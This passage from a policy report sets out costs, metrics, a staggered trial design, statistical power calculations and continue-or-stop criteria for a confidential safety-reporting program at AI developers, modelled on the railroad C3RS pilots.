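Railroads have published few cost figures. Site 2's review team cost an estimated $240,000 to $300,000 a year. The two passenger railroads had about 1,400 and 1,700 eligible employees when they started, so the team cost roughly $140 to $215 a year per eligible employee. Ranney and colleagues did not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits, partly because several departments might share the cost of one fix.

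The FRA also paid for NASA's work, the training of review teams and the evaluation, so C3RS members did not have to. A developer would have to pay for all of this itself.

The estimates below assume that an employee costs the company $600,000 a year, including equity, and works 230 days. The custodian's and evaluator's fees are guesses.

| Item | Working days per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
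| Review team of seven, one day a week each | 322 | $840,000 |
| Program manager, full time | 230 | $600,000 |
| One hour of training for 2,000 staff | 250 | $650,000 |
| One engineer, half time, for audits | 115 | $300,000 |
| Custodian, with four staff and secure systems | – | $1,500,000 |
| Outside evaluator | – | $300,000 |
| Total | 917 | $4,190,000 |

The program would therefore take the time of about four full-time employees and cost around $4.2 million a year, not counting the fixes. That is less than 1 percent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer under California law. Railroads could offset some of the cost with savings from disciplinary hearings they no longer held, but a developer that rarely holds formal hearings would save little this way.

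### What to count instead of derailments

Before the program opens, a developer should write down which measures it will use in place of derailments. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose whichever figures improved. Four measures are worth collecting, though each can mislead.

**Repeat lapses** show whether fixes work. After the company marks a fix as complete, the evaluator counts lapses with the same cause over the next 12 months, using audits and logs as well as reports. The evaluator, not the review team, should decide whether the cause is the same, because the team will prefer to see a new problem rather than a failed fix.

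**Time to detection** is the time from the start of a lapse until someone responsible learns of it. The average can get worse when the program starts to succeed. If ten monitors have been off for a year and staff report them all in the first month, the average will jump. A better measure is the share of lapses beginning in the current half-year that somebody noticed within a week. Lapses that only an audit uncovered count as unnoticed.

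**The share of serious incidents that followed a report** is the easiest measure to misread, because it falls when managers prevent incidents that staff warned about. Suppose 24 serious incidents are on course to happen and staff warn of 12 of them. If managers ignore every warning, all 24 happen, and half of them followed a report. If managers act on the warnings and prevent nine incidents, 15 happen, and only three of those (20 percent) followed a report. The developer should therefore also count the hazards it removed after a report and investigate every incident it had been warned about.

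**Concerns first raised in exit interviews** are the measure closest to the program's original aim, which is to hear about lapses while people still work at the company. The custodian, which has no say over references or equity, should ask departing staff whether they know of a safety lapse they never reported and, if so, why they didn't report it. It should record disagreements over strategy separately. The numbers will be small and people who leave are not typical of those who stay, so the reasons they give may be more useful than the count.

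### Using later groups as a comparison

A developer can get a better comparison than the rail pilots had by opening the program to its four groups in a random order. The groups that have not yet joined show what would have happened without the program.

| Group | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | In program | In program | In program | In program |
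| B | Comparison | In program | In program | In program |
| C | Comparison | Comparison | In program | In program |
| D | Comparison | Comparison | Comparison | In program |

If lapses fall in every group in month 4, the cause is probably something other than the program, such as a new software tool. The program is a much more likely cause if lapses fall in each group soon after it joins. Drawing lots for the order matters because the keenest managers would otherwise volunteer first, and their teams might have improved without the program.

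The groups will not stay fully separate. Engineers change teams, and a release gate added because of Group A's reports would also protect Group D, so the evaluator would underestimate the program's effect. The company should still apply an important fix everywhere at once, because leaving a known hazard in place to get cleaner data would be indefensible. The evaluator can record the date of the fix and account for it in the analysis.

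The trial could also treat staff unfairly. If engineers from Groups A and D cause a lapse together, the company should protect both when either reports it. Staff in the later groups need to keep their ordinary channels for raising concerns.

### How long it takes to detect an improvement

Suppose a developer has two serious lapses a month, each of which could have led to severe harm if nothing else had prevented it. If the program cuts these by 40 percent, to 1.2 a month, how many months of data would the developer need to detect the change?

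Assume that lapses occur independently at a steady rate, as in the earlier calculation for reports. After T months on each side of the start, the company expects 2T lapses before and 1.2T after. The natural logarithm of the ratio between two such counts has a variance of about 1/(2T) + 1/(1.2T). To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent and have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, the logarithm of the true ratio has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations from zero. This gives:

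T = 2.8² × (1/2 + 1/1.2) ÷ (ln 0.6)² = 7.84 × 1.333 ÷ 0.261 ≈ 40

The developer would need 40 months of data from before the program and 40 from after it, almost seven years in all. It would expect 80 lapses in the first period and 48 in the second.

A fall of 40 percent is also optimistic, since the best rail pilot achieved about that much. The table shows how many months each period would have to last for falls of other sizes, and for several developers pooling their counts.

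| True fall in serious lapses | One developer (2 a month) | Three developers (6 a month) | Five developers (10 a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 177 | 59 | 35 |
| 40% | 40 | 13 | 8 |
| 60% | 16 | 5 | 3 |

By pooling their data, five similar developers could detect a 40 percent fall with only eight months of data from before the program started and eight from after. But they would have to define a serious lapse in the same way, and the program would have to work equally well at all of them. If it failed at one, as it did at one of the four rail pilots, the average fall would be 32 percent and each period would have to last 13 months. The periods would also have to be longer if lapses came in clusters. If the variance of the monthly count were twice what the model assumes, every period would double.

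Developers would also have to trust each other with their counts. Site 1 left C3RS partly over fears about what a shared database would reveal. A common custodian could collect the counts and publish only the combined total, which is enough for the calculation.

Comparison groups make the result more convincing but require even more data. If the developer's two lapses a month were split evenly between teams inside and outside the program, detecting the same fall would take 140 months of data from each group. The staggered rollout at a single company therefore can't show whether serious lapses have declined.

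A trial can work for common lapses, because a company can find more of them by checking more runs. Suppose an audit finds a missing monitor, a wrong setting or an unfinished test in 5 percent of runs, and the program reduces this to 3 percent. A before-and-after comparison needs about 1,500 audited runs from each period. A comparison between teams inside and outside the program needs about 3,400 from each group in each period. Software could check that many in days. A developer can also use its logs to audit last year's runs for a baseline, provided that nobody has deleted them, whereas a railroad can't go back and inspect last year's switches.

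The audits can catch only what the logs record, so they would miss a safety finding that never reached the release committee. The common cause hypothesis is also unproven, so fewer wrong settings would not guarantee fewer catastrophic failures.

The developer should divide whatever it counts by the amount of work done, just as the evaluators at Site 1 divided by the number of cars moved. If AI agents run ten times as many tests next year, the number of lapses could rise even though each test has become safer.

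### Whether to continue, change or stop

After three years, the figures for serious lapses will probably be ambiguous. A company might find 72 lapses in old logs from the three years before the program and 54 in the three years after it opened, with the same amount of work. That is a 25 percent fall, but the data would fit anything from a 47 percent fall to a 7 percent rise. Because the result is not statistically significant, executives could wrongly conclude that the program had failed.

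It makes more sense to judge the trial by what its most likely result is worth. If the program prevented 18 serious lapses and cost $12.6 million over three years, each lapse cost $700,000 to prevent. A company that would pay more than that to avoid a serious lapse should continue the program, unless the other evidence is unfavorable.

That evidence should include signs that can emerge within three years. The thresholds below are judgments, but rail programs offer two reference points. About 56 percent of reports at three of the pilots contained information that was new to the railroad, and Washington Metro carried out more than 90 percent of the changes its review teams recommended.

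| What to check | Continue | Change | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to punish | Kept every time | Disputes take more than a month to settle | Company punishes a protected reporter and refuses to reverse it |
| Confidentiality | No reporter identified | A manager works out who wrote an edited report | Company deliberately tries to identify a reporter |
| Reports that contain news | 40% or more | 20–40% | Below 20% |
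| Approved fixes finished on time | 80% or more | 50–80% | Below 50% |
| Audited lapses that staff had already reported | Half or more, or rising | Below half and flat | Below half and falling |
| Yearly staff ballot | Majority in favor | Majority in favor, but few people vote | Majority against |

A broken promise, a deliberate attempt to identify a reporter or a lost ballot should stop the program immediately, even in its first year, because inviting more reports would put people at risk. The other three signs should lead to closure only if they persist for a year after the company has tried to correct them. Suppose only 15 percent of reports tell managers something they didn't already know. The company might find that staff are afraid to report anything new, and appoint a different custodian. If the share were still 15 percent a year later, it would be fair to stop.

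A low number of reports or a first-year rise in recorded lapses should not by itself end the program. Better survey scores alone do not justify keeping it.

If the company does stop, it should publish its reasons, finish the fixes it has already approved and keep protecting everyone who reported.
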